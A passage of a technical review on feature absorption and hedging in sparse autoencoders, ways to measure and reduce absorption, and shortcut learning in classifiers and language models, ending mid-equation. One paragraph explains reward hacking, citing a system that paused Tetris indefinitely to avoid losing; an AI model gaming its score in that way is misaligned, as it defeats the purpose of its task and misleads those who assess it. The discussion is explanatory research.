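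They then imposed the limit of five active latents on a dictionary made of the true features. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE. The true dictionary leaves out about six features on an average input, while the trained SAE's mixed latents recover part of what is missing by exploiting the correlations. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against sparsity. At this L0, such a plot would rank the true dictionary below the incorrect one.

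A smaller model shows which features mix. It has five features, with an average of two present, and one of them is correlated with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained some of the feature they were correlated with, with the same sign as the correlation, and none of one another. Since the SAE started at the correct solution, minimizing the loss must have moved it away.

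Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a version of hedging in which too few latents are active, and they argue that it is common. In their SAEs for two small language models, sparse probes performed best at an L0 of around 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

By contrast, Chanin and colleagues found in the absorption paper that first-letter latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The two studies used different SAEs, and the absorption paper tested only spelling, while the other study covered more than 100 tasks. Both findings could be right if the best L0 differs between latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect. The SAE with latents 6510 and 1085 has an L0 of 59, so it may hedge as well as absorb.

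### Concepts with two ends

Latents in the standard designs can't have negative activations. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this breaks up concepts that a model represents as two ends of one direction, such as male and female. The SAE must either use a separate latent for each end or lose one end. Their alternative keeps the activations with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative. One of its latents was positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

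In a standard SAE, a latent labelled "gender" would therefore not fire on half the relevant words. A second latent fires on those words, but this isn't absorption, because the second latent supplies the opposite direction. Two opposite latents may still represent separate features rather than one two-ended feature. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues stored separate features at opposite ends of a single dimension, and a latent that allows both signs would wrongly merge them.

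### Conflicting uses of "absorption" and "hedging"

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that a parent direction replaces its children once the penalty λ reaches a threshold. The threshold is lower when more children are present. If each child differs from the parent by α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.33 with four.

The two senses of "absorption" cause different problems for someone searching for a feature. If "fruit" has replaced its child features, there is no "apple" latent to find. When "apple" has absorbed "fruit", a search for "fruit" finds a latent that does not activate on apples. The first case is more like hedging, in which a feature also has no latent of its own and reconstruction also gets worse.

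Zhang and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier work. They say the original notion of absorption concerns whether a child's latent fires on all members of a concept, but it concerns a parent's latent that fails to fire on some of them. They define hedging as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder, and they discount it in Pythia-160M, a small language model, because the median cosine similarity between encoder and decoder was 0.94. But according to *Feature Hedging*, hedging alters the encoder and decoder in the same way, so a high similarity is not evidence against it. A mismatch is more typical of absorption. In the family of weights from the absorption proof, full absorption gives the parent's encoder row and decoder column a cosine similarity of 0.71.

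Their evidence from Pythia-160M is mixed. They preregistered a test that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's estimated threshold and a measure of parent coding, but the correlation was +0.41. They traced this failure to the effect of family size and developed another measure comparing how well the dictionary's columns match the parent and the children. On new families of words, this measure's correlation with the threshold was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. This supports their theory, but they devised the measure after the first test failed and have applied it to only one model. Neither test examines whether a parent's latent fails to activate on some of its children, so the results provide little evidence about absorption in the original sense.

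### Telling the errors apart

| Error | Cause | What fires | What the decoder columns contain | In a wider SAE | In a sparser SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Extra latents and pressure for sparsity | One of several narrow latents | A narrow version of the concept in each | More common | More common |
| Absorption | Pressure for sparsity, with nested features | The child's latent in place of the parent's | The parent alone in one, parent and child in the other | More common | More common |
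| Hedging | Squared error, with too few latents | The one latent available | A mixture of correlated features | Less severe | Slightly worse at very low L0 |
| Mixing at low L0 | Squared error, with too few active latents | As many latents as the limit allows | Mixtures of correlated features | Remains, and the L0 needed rises | More severe |
| Broken two-ended concept | No negative activations | A different latent for each end | Opposite directions | No direct effect | No direct effect |
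| Parent replacing children | A cost for each active latent | The parent's latent | Only what the children share | Not part of the theory | More likely |

The sparser Gemma Scope SAEs tend to have first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, and the words these latents miss are harder to classify. A missed word counts as absorption only if another active latent supplies the first-letter direction. If none does, the reconstruction has lost the first letter, and a high threshold or a tight limit on active latents is a more likely cause.

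Absorption can also occur without a mismatch between encoder and decoder. *Sparse but Wrong* includes a proof for two latents with tied weights, only one of which may fire on each input. In its worked example, the parent occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs and with the child on another 40 per cent, and the child never occurs alone. The correct dictionary has an average squared error of 0.4. The paper proves that if one latent stays on the child, mixing some of the child into the other lowers this error.

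But a different pair of latents, one along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂, removes the error altogether. When both features are present, the second latent has an activation of 1.41 and the first has 1, so only the second is kept. The parent's latent is then silent and the child's latent supplies the parent's direction, which fits the definition of absorption. Here the parent's latent is silenced by competition between latents, rather than by subtraction as in an L1 SAE, so comparing the encoder with the decoder would miss this case.

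One latent can also show both hedging and absorption. Chanin and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, a design in which the first latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, on a parent feature with three children that were present in 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's appearances. At the best setting they found, the parent's latent showed slight hedging with the most common child and slight absorption with the rarest. When the three children were equally common, the two effects roughly cancelled and the latent looked almost perfect. A diagnosis therefore has to specify a pair of features, because the same latent can behave differently with another pair.

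## How absorption is measured and which dictionary designs reduce it

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes absorption as a relative of feature splitting that is harder to measure. One difficulty is that nobody can list every parent and child feature that a language model represents. The standard measure therefore uses a word's first letter as the parent and allows the child to be any latent that supplies the first-letter direction in place of the usual one. First letters work well because they can be labeled without manual annotation and Gemma-2-2B identifies them reliably.

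### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues calculate an SAE's absorption rate for a letter as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the letter on the model's activations at the word's position, using 80 per cent of the words. Keep the rest for testing.
2. Find the main latents. Train k-sparse probes on the SAE's latents, starting with k = 1, and keep adding latents as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03. This prevents a harmless split, such as separate latents for "l" and "L", from counting as absorption.
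3. Collect the test words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. If there are more than 200, draw 200 at random and estimate the total from those.
4. For each of these words, estimate how far ablating each latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters. Chanin and colleagues use integrated gradients, which approximates the ablations by adding up gradients along a path between two inputs.
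5. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
6. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

Here is an example with invented counts. The probe for S classifies 900 test words correctly. The best single latent gives an F1 of 0.78, a second latent raises it to 0.85, and a third raises it to 0.86. The second latent adds more than 0.03 and the third does not, so S has two main latents. Both are silent on 120 of the 900 words, and the ablations sort those words like this:

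| Result of the ablations (invented) | Words | Absorbed? |
|---|---|---|
| One latent leads by at least 1.0, with a cosine above 0.025 | 72 | Yes |
| One latent leads by at least 1.0, with a cosine of 0.025 or less | 12 | No |
| No latent leads by 1.0 | 36 | No |

The absorption rate is 72 / 900, or 8 per cent. The main latents miss 13 per cent of the words, so absorption accounts for 60 per cent of the misses in this example.

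Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and report similar results for any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05, any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0. Passing the cosine threshold is weak evidence by itself. In a space of about 2,000 dimensions, roughly the size of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative, so many unrelated latents come close to the threshold or pass it. Chanin and colleagues use it as a quick filter before the ablations, which provide most of the evidence. Most of the absorbing latents they found had a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15.

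They also tried a different score for step 4, comparing the correct letter with the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average of the wrong letters. On layers 0 to 3, this gave almost the same curve, with slightly higher absorption rates.

### Absorption in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Chanin and colleagues applied the measure to the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. They found absorption in every SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern by layer. It also varied widely between letters, and the letters with the most absorption differed from one SAE to another. The latent for a particular letter can therefore be much less reliable than the average over all 26 letters suggests.

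To check whether absorption also occurs outside Gemma Scope, they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They also trained TopK SAEs on Llama. Absorption occurred in these SAEs too, but there were too few to rank the designs.

Both trends fit the explanation that absorption reduces latent activity. A tighter limit on active latents makes each saved activation more valuable. A wider dictionary has room for more latents that respond to single words, each of which can absorb a first letter.

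Denser SAEs reduce absorption, but in the densest Gemma Scope SAEs, the first-letter latents fire on many wrong words as well as most of the right ones. No SAE matched the linear probe on this task at any setting. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting width and sparsity cannot solve the absorption problem.

### What the rate misses

The ablation step stops working in the later layers. To answer a spelling question, Gemma-2-2B first gathers information at the word's position. Around layer 18, its attention heads copy the first letter to the position where the answer will appear. Ablating a latent at the word's position in later layers barely changes the answer, even if the latent has absorbed the letter. The measure therefore does not cover layers 18 to 25, though Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues there.

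The rate is probably too low in the layers it does cover. It counts a word only if the main latents do not fire at all and one other latent clearly dominates. In the invented example, two latents might both contribute on some of the 36 words, with neither clearly dominating. The main latents might also fire at a fifth of their usual strength on another 90 words. That would be partial absorption, but those words would never reach the ablation step. Counting both groups would raise the rate from 8 to 22 per cent.

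The most serious limit of the procedure is that it needs labelled examples to train the probe and a prompt that makes the model output the property as a single token. Both are easy to get for first letters, but not for bias or deceptive behaviour. Chanin and colleagues are concerned about latents for these properties, whose failure to activate would do more harm. A low absorption rate on spelling is only indirect evidence about such latents.

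### The absorption scores in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a set of eight tests for SAEs, one of which measures absorption without ablation. This test adopts a change that Chanin and colleagues proposed in an appendix, and measures how much of the first-letter direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction.

Let p be the probe's direction, with length one. A latent's contribution along p is its activation times the dot product of its decoder column with p. Let M be the sum of these contributions over the main latents, A the sum over other latents that contribute a positive amount, and R the amount of p in the model's activation. If the probe classifies the word correctly and M is less than R, the word's score is

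A / (A + M)

A word scores zero if A / R is below a chosen threshold. The SAE's score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the activation contains 10 units of the "starts with S" direction. The main latents supply 2 and other latents supply 7, so the score is 7 / 9, or 0.78. The original rate would count this word as zero, because a main latent fires on it.

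The projection works at every layer, and it covers cases where the main latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorption. Karvonen and colleagues inspected SAEs by hand and found that in some, most cases had one or both of these patterns. But the projection provides weaker evidence than an ablation, because it shows only that a latent contributes the first-letter direction to the reconstruction, not that the model's answer depends on that contribution.

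*Feature Hedging*, by Chanin and colleagues, describes two versions of the SAEBench score. The first, which researchers usually call full absorption, counts words on which the main latents fail and another latent fires in their place. The second, the "absorption fraction", also counts partial absorption, as in the formula above. Researchers usually call its average mean absorption. The word in the example would add nothing to full absorption and 0.78 to the total for mean absorption.

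Papers also report different settings. Karvonen and colleagues list a threshold of 0 for A / R and a minimum cosine of −1, which together exclude nothing. Zhu and colleagues give the original SAEBench settings as 0.4 and 0.025. The settings probably differ because the strict ones are for full absorption and the open ones are for mean absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE that learns a hierarchy of features, adds a rule that a latent represents a first letter only if its F1 exceeds 0.4. Absorption figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable, and the safest comparisons are between SAEs that one team trained and scored in the same way.

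The open settings can also produce a positive score when there is no absorption. Suppose a main latent supplies 8 of the 10 units, and dozens of unrelated latents overlap slightly with the probe by chance. If their positive overlaps add up to 3 and their negative ones to −1, the total is 10 and the score is 3 / 11, or 0.27, even though no latent has replaced the main one.

A blog post by kubadvorak, *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, reports that the standard metric finds too much absorption for a property that is spread over many latents and has no causal role. The effect was small and was shown for only one property, and a 2026 audit of SAEBench did not examine the absorption score. Chance overlap would tend to raise the scores of SAEs with more active latents, but Karvonen and colleagues found less absorption in those SAEs, so this kind of overcounting cannot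 explain the link between sparsity and absorption.

### Searching for absorption without labels

Comparing SAEs of different sizes can reveal absorption without a probe. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) does this by tracing related latents across SAEs trained on a small language model of children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". The matching latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents fires on most of these words but not on "Lily", which has its own latent. This is an example of absorption in a feature unrelated to spelling.

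The comparison is reliable only if the small SAE represents the broad concept accurately. But small SAEs are more prone to hedging, so the latent may fire on words that tend to accompany the concept. Researchers can use disagreements between the two SAEs to find cases to examine, but they still have to decide which SAE is wrong.

Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for a mismatch between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column. In the family of weights from their proof, full absorption by one child lowers the cosine similarity between the row and the column to 0.71. If n children at right angles to one another have each absorbed the parent, the similarity falls to 1/√(1 + n), which is 0.5 for three children and 0.33 for eight. A program could check every latent in a dictionary for this mismatch in seconds.

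They have not tested the idea as a detector, and they warn that an encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons. For example, when feature directions overlap, an encoder row may need to subtract interference from features unrelated to any hierarchy. Low similarity is therefore a reason to inspect a latent, but high similarity does not rule out absorption, because absorption through competition between latents need not produce a mismatch.

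Another proposal detects absorption from ablation effects. Suppose the "short" latent in one SAE has absorbed the "starts with S" feature, and a second SAE at a slightly later point in the model has separate latents for "short" and "starts with S". Ablating the first SAE's "short" latent on the token "short" changes both later latents. Ablating its "starts with S" latent on "Sam" changes only the later "starts with S" latent. The first SAE's two latents have overlapping effects but never fire on the same token, and a program could search for pairs with both properties.

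The researchers who tried this on Gemma-2-2B report that it does not yet work. Some of the pairs it returned seemed unrelated, and others did fire together once the researchers wrote a suitable prompt. Pairs of single-word latents also caused errors. For example, latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and never fire on the same token, but neither has absorbed anything from the other. The researchers had hoped the similarity scores would form two separate groups, one for absorption and one for everything else, but the scores did not.

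In theory, the method can also miss absorption. If the later SAE has absorbed the same feature in the same way, ablating "short" changes only the later "short" latent, and the overlap disappears. Two SAEs on neighbouring layers could easily share the same absorption, since hierarchy causes it in SAEs generally.

### Tied weights

Tying each encoder row to its decoder column rules out the mismatch on which absorption depends in Chanin and colleagues' proof.

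Suppose a tied SAE has one latent along the parent feature, f₁, and another along the sum of f₁ and the child feature, f₂. When both features are present, the second latent alone could reconstruct the input. But the first latent also fires, because its encoder row detects f₁, so the reconstruction contains f₁ twice and has a squared error of 1. A tied SAE with separate latents along f₁ and f₂ has no error, so a light L1 penalty no longer favours absorption.

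The protection disappears if only the k strongest latents may fire, because the sum latent can then outrank the parent's latent. Tied weights also don't prevent hedging, and a tied encoder cannot be adjusted separately from the decoder to subtract interference between overlapping features. The argument for tied weights comes from small cases like this one, so it gives little indication of how large any improvement would be in a language model.

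### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues change the training loss so that silencing a parent's latent has a cost. Their design is named after the Russian nesting dolls. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. With dᵢ for the decoder column of latent i, the reconstruction from the first m latents is

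x̂ₘ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

and the loss adds up the errors for every size m in a list M:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + αL

The sum runs over the sizes in M. L is an auxiliary term taken from Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs, and α sets its weight. This version has no sparsity penalty because BatchTopK limits the number of active latents. The sizes can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch.

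The parent and child from the absorption proof show how this works. Put the parent's latent in an inner dictionary and the child's latent outside it. When both features are present, the inner dictionary has only the parent's latent, with an activation of 1 − δ. Its squared error is 1 + δ², where 1 is for the missing child and δ² is for the missing part of the parent. If there is also an L1 penalty, absorption saves λδ, as it did before. The loss on such an input therefore changes by

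δ² − λδ

which is lowest at δ = λ/2. In the standard SAE, full absorption was best at any positive λ. Here a light penalty leaves almost none.

Bussmann and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with a tree of features, where a child feature could appear only with its parent. A standard SAE with one latent per feature showed absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, the parents' latents kept firing regardless of which children were present, and the decoder columns closely matched the true features.

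The loss protects against absorption only when an inner dictionary contains the parent's latent but not the child's. If the smallest dictionary contains both latents, every term in the sum includes both, and the loss discourages absorption no more than it would without inner dictionaries. The same is true if both latents lie outside all the inner dictionaries. In the version that *C²R* used for comparison, the inner dictionaries contained 1/32, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of the latents, so a pair in the last half of the dictionary was unprotected. Drawing the sizes at random makes it less likely that a pair will go unprotected throughout training.

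The best evidence from language models comes from SAEBench, for which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on the same data from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, and standard L1 SAEs had the most. Absorption grew with dictionary size in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. On the tests with the clearest differences, which included absorption, hierarchical designs led by 30 to 40 per cent. The advantage was clearest with 40 to 200 active latents and often disappeared above 200.

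It is harder to judge how much Matryoshka SAEs worsen reconstruction. Bussmann and colleagues call the loss minor. With fewer than 100 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs came fifth of the seven designs in Karvonen and colleagues' test of how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction. *C²R* rates their reconstruction less favourably and leaves them out of its absorption comparison of designs with high reconstruction fidelity. Matryoshka SAEs also take somewhat longer to train.

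Hedging is a further cost, because each inner dictionary is a narrow SAE. Suppose the inner dictionary has one latent, tilted from the parent towards the child by an angle θ, and the full dictionary adds a second. The second latent can repair the error when both features are present. It can't do so when the parent is alone, since that would require a negative activation. With no sparsity penalty, the total error is

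2p₁₀ sin²θ + p₁₁(1 − sin 2θ)

and it is lowest where tan 2θ = p₁₁/p₁₀. In the toy model of absorption, where p₁₀ is 0.20 and p₁₁ is 0.05, the best angle is 7 degrees. The parent's latent then contains 0.12 times as much of the child as of the parent, compared with 0.24 for a single latent trained alone. The full dictionary's error halves the hedging but does not remove it. This fits the trained Matryoshka SAE in *Feature Hedging*, whose parent latent hedged slightly with its most common child.

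Zhang and colleagues identify another possible drawback, which is that a Matryoshka SAE may lose the child features. If an inner dictionary fixes one latent on the parent, the full dictionary gains only α² by adding each child, where α is again the size of the child's distinctive part. The penalty at which a parent replaces its children therefore falls to α². For two children with α = 1, it falls from 2 to 1. At penalties between these values, a Matryoshka SAE would drop the details that distinguish an apple from a pear, while a standard SAE would keep them. They present this as a heuristic argument, though it agreed with their tests on artificial data.

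### Orthogonality and consistency penalties

A designer can also discourage absorption by penalising similar decoder columns. In the toy model, the true parent and child features are at right angles, but when the child's latent has fully absorbed the parent, the two decoder columns have a cosine similarity of 0.71. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) uses this kind of penalty.

A simple version adds γ times the squared cosine between two columns to the loss. For small δ, absorption then adds about γδ² to the loss and removes about λp₁₁δ, so the loss is lowest when δ is about λp₁₁/(2γ). A large enough γ makes absorption negligible in the toy model.

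A similarity penalty may work less well in language models than in the toy model. The latent that absorbed "starts with S" on "short" has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, because most of its column represents other things about the word. The squared cosine is 0.014, compared with 0.5 in the toy model, so a penalty on squared similarity would be far weaker. Some true features may also have similar directions, and the penalty would push their latents apart and make them less accurate.

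*C²R* compared OrtSAE with its own method, which adds a loss term that rewards consistency across inputs. It applied the term to BatchTopK SAEs and compared designs on the SAEBench tests at 60, 80, 100 and 120 active latents. Its SAEs had lower rates of absorption and splitting than TopK, BatchTopK and OrtSAE, and the least similar decoder columns. This claim excludes Matryoshka SAEs, so the result supports *C²R* as an option for people who need accurate reconstruction, but does not establish that the method produces the least absorption overall.

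### Subspace-aware SAEs

The designs above still give each latent one direction. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue that a single direction is the wrong unit for features that occupy several dimensions. For example, the months of the year form a ring in the activations of the language model Mistral-7B.

A flat circle shows the difficulty. Two latents at right angles can represent every point on it if both may fire and either sign is allowed. If only one may fire at a time, staying within 10 per cent of the radius takes 16 directions, and staying within 5 per cent takes 32. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. For a feature with d dimensions and at most k active latents, where k is less than d, the number of directions needed grows at least in proportion to

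(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the size of the feature's activation and ε is the permitted error.

An L1 penalty favours extra latents even when two existing ones could represent the same point. A point of length 1 midway between two perpendicular latents requires an activation of about 0.71 from each, for a total L1 of 1.41. A new latent pointing straight at it needs an activation of only 1. Absorption reduces total activation in the same way.

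The SASA design groups latents so that each group covers a subspace. It selects a fixed number of groups for each input and does not count the directions within a group separately, so the sparsity limit no longer favours splitting a feature that fits inside one group. A further penalty limits how many dimensions a group uses. In Mistral-7B, a single SASA group contains the whole ring of months in calendar order, while a standard SAE divides the months among many latents.

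Dalili and Mahdavi report that SASA has less absorption than standard SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. In a comparison on GPT-2 with matched budgets, SASA had less absorption for families of concepts and predicted their members more accurately from a few coordinates, but its reconstruction was worse.

The mechanism should help most when parent and child belong to the same group, since one active group can then represent both. If "starts with S" is in one group and "short" in another, using only the "short" group still saves an activation, so that group can absorb the letter feature. Groups are also harder to interpret than single latents. A researcher who knows that the months group is active still has to interpret the directions inside it to learn which month it represents.

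### Changing the training data

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) attributes absorption partly to words that often appear together. It uses masking during training to disrupt those patterns, instead of changing the shape of the dictionary. The paper responds to earlier findings that probes trained on SAE latents generalise poorly to new kinds of data, and it reports less absorption and more robust SAEs.

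Masking could plausibly help with pairs that often occur together without one implying the other, such as a name and a topic that often appear in the same texts, because making them appear together less often would weaken the incentive for absorption. It is less clear how masking would help when the child implies the parent, since the word "short" starts with S no matter how the surrounding text is masked.

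## What shortcut learning is and how it gives right answers for wrong reasons

A shortcut is a fault in the model's own computation, so a better dictionary would not repair it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used the term "shortcut learning" to group a range of failures that researchers had studied separately under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

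The simplest case is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with this layout, but it did no better than guessing once the researchers changed the layout, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training images equally well, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

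Those images don't show which rule the designer wants. Shape is the core feature and location is a shortcut feature only because the designer intended the network to recognise shapes.

### A formal definition

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three ways in which earlier researchers defined a shortcut: by its failure on data from a different source, by the lack of a causal link between cue and label, or by its sensitivity to tiny adversarial changes. They propose a measure that compares a model's answers on pairs of inputs. When a core feature determines the label in a two-class task, the measure reduces to

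shortcut bias = (P + Q) / 2

P is the fraction of pairs with the same core feature but different shortcut features to which the model wrongly gives different labels. Q is the fraction of pairs with different core features but the same shortcut feature to which the model wrongly gives the same label. The bias is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut, because it gets all of these pairs wrong, and 0 for a model that uses only the core feature.

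If both features are binary, each of these pairs contains exactly one conflicting example, an input on which the core and shortcut features point to different answers. A dataset without conflicting examples has no such pairs, so nobody can calculate the bias.

The measure also picks up ordinary mistakes. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 without using any cue. Li and colleagues prove that, if a core feature exists, every model with some right and some wrong answers has at least one shortcut feature by their definition. Their definition is much broader than the usual one, partly because they count almost any two-valued property of the input as a feature.

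### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell cows from camels, and in every training and test photograph the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. A model that uses only the ground scores 100 per cent, and so does one that recognises the animals. The two would give different answers for a cow on sand or a camel on grass, but the collection has no such photographs.

Now suppose that 50 of 1,000 test photographs are conflicting examples:

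| Model | Correct on 950 ordinary photographs | Correct on 50 conflicting examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the ground | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Uses only the animal, perfectly | 950 | 50 | 100% |
| Uses only the animal, with 6% errors throughout | 893 | 47 | 94% |

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the model that ignores the animals over the imperfect model that recognises them. Researchers therefore often divide the test set into groups by label and cue, such as cows on sand, and report the lowest accuracy in any group, called worst-group accuracy. The ground model scores 0 per cent on this measure.

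Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, produced the same reversal in a real classifier. They trained networks to tell dogs from cats using photographs with a faint watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. They trained other networks with the watermark on half of each class. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for which guessing gives 0.5. On test images with the 80/20 split of watermarks, the first networks scored 0.92 and the second 0.89. On test images with the watermark on half of each class, the first networks scored 0.79 and the second 0.89.

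### Overfitting, memorised answers and exploited scorers

Geirhos and colleagues place shortcuts between overfitting and the intended solution. An ordinary held-out test detects overfitting because an overfitted model gives the right answers on its training examples but fails on new examples from the same source. The test doesn't detect a shortcut, because a model that relies on one gives the right answers on those new examples too.

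A model may also score well by reproducing memorised answers if the test questions were in its training data. Testing it on new questions of the same kind exposes memorisation but not shortcut learning, because a model that detects grass instead of cows will still correctly label new photographs of cows on grass.

A model can rely on a shortcut and also memorise the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the training images. The networks reached almost 99 per cent accuracy in training, so they must have correctly classified at least roughly four-fifths of the training images where the background did not match. But one of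 the networks, a ResNet-18, correctly classified only 46 per cent of new images of waterbirds on land.

Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a loophole in the scoring rule, is harder to separate from shortcut learning. Geirhos and colleagues treat it as the form that shortcuts take in systems trained by reward, and mention an algorithm that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. To exploit a scorer deliberately, however, a system must represent how the scorer works and distinguish a high score from a completed task. A grass detector needs no information about its scorer, and trial and error could have produced the Tetris pause without such information.

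### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2 per cent were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from a network of hospitals in Indiana. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861 on the two sets combined, even though it uses no information from the lungs.

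A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from both combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Within a single hospital's images, knowing the hospital cannot help separate sick patients from healthy ones. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from ranking one hospital's patients above the other's. The network scored 0.815 on the Indiana images.

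Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the markers that show left and right on an X-ray, but many other regions of the image also contributed.

The cue was therefore available and useful. To test whether networks use it, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5 per cent of patients overall had pneumonia. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed each hospital's rate while keeping the overall rate and the size of the training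 set fixed. However, the Indiana scores are imprecise, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also could not identify every difference between the hospitals.

Two years later, many developers of COVID-19 detectors took their positive and negative cases from entirely different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using 112,120 negative images from the NIH and 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in Spain.

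They then edited individual X-rays. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for each image moved towards the diagnosis that usually accompanied its new marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

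The Spanish data also had differences in positioning, so some of the performance that carried over to new hospitals may have come from the same shortcut. Cropping the images to the lungs doesn't necessarily help. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes networks that still used source-specific cues after cropping. One hypothesis in the paper is that a scanner reserved for COVID-19 patients could leave a recognisable signature.

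### Negation words in a language model

Language models can use shortcuts of the same kind. In the MultiNLI dataset, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. Words such as "no" and "never" are more common in second sentences that contradict the first, so a model can do fairly well by detecting them. A model that relied on this shortcut would fail on a pair such as "All the guests left before midnight" and "No guest was there at one in the morning", where the second sentence has a negation but follows from the first.

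In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on this task. Its accuracy was 82.8 per cent on average but 65.9 per cent in the worst group. The gap was larger when BERT classified online comments as toxic or harmless, where mentions of a religion, race or gender are correlated with the toxic label. Its accuracy on that task was 92.1 per cent on average and 55.6 per cent in the worst group.

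A model that only detected negation would misclassify every pair like the one about the guests, so BERT must have used other information too. Some groups may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) still used BERT and these two datasets to study shortcuts. BERT is tiny by current standards, so these figures show that the fault occurs in language models, but not how common it is in the largest ones. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study as evidence that large language models also use dataset-specific shortcuts.

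### Why training favours some cues

Which cue a network relies on depends both on how well the cue predicts the label and on how easily the network can extract it, which researchers call availability. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied the two independently and found that a network may prefer the more available cue even when another cue predicts the label better.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Let c be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let s be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The model answers "cow" when this score is positive:

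score = 3us + vc

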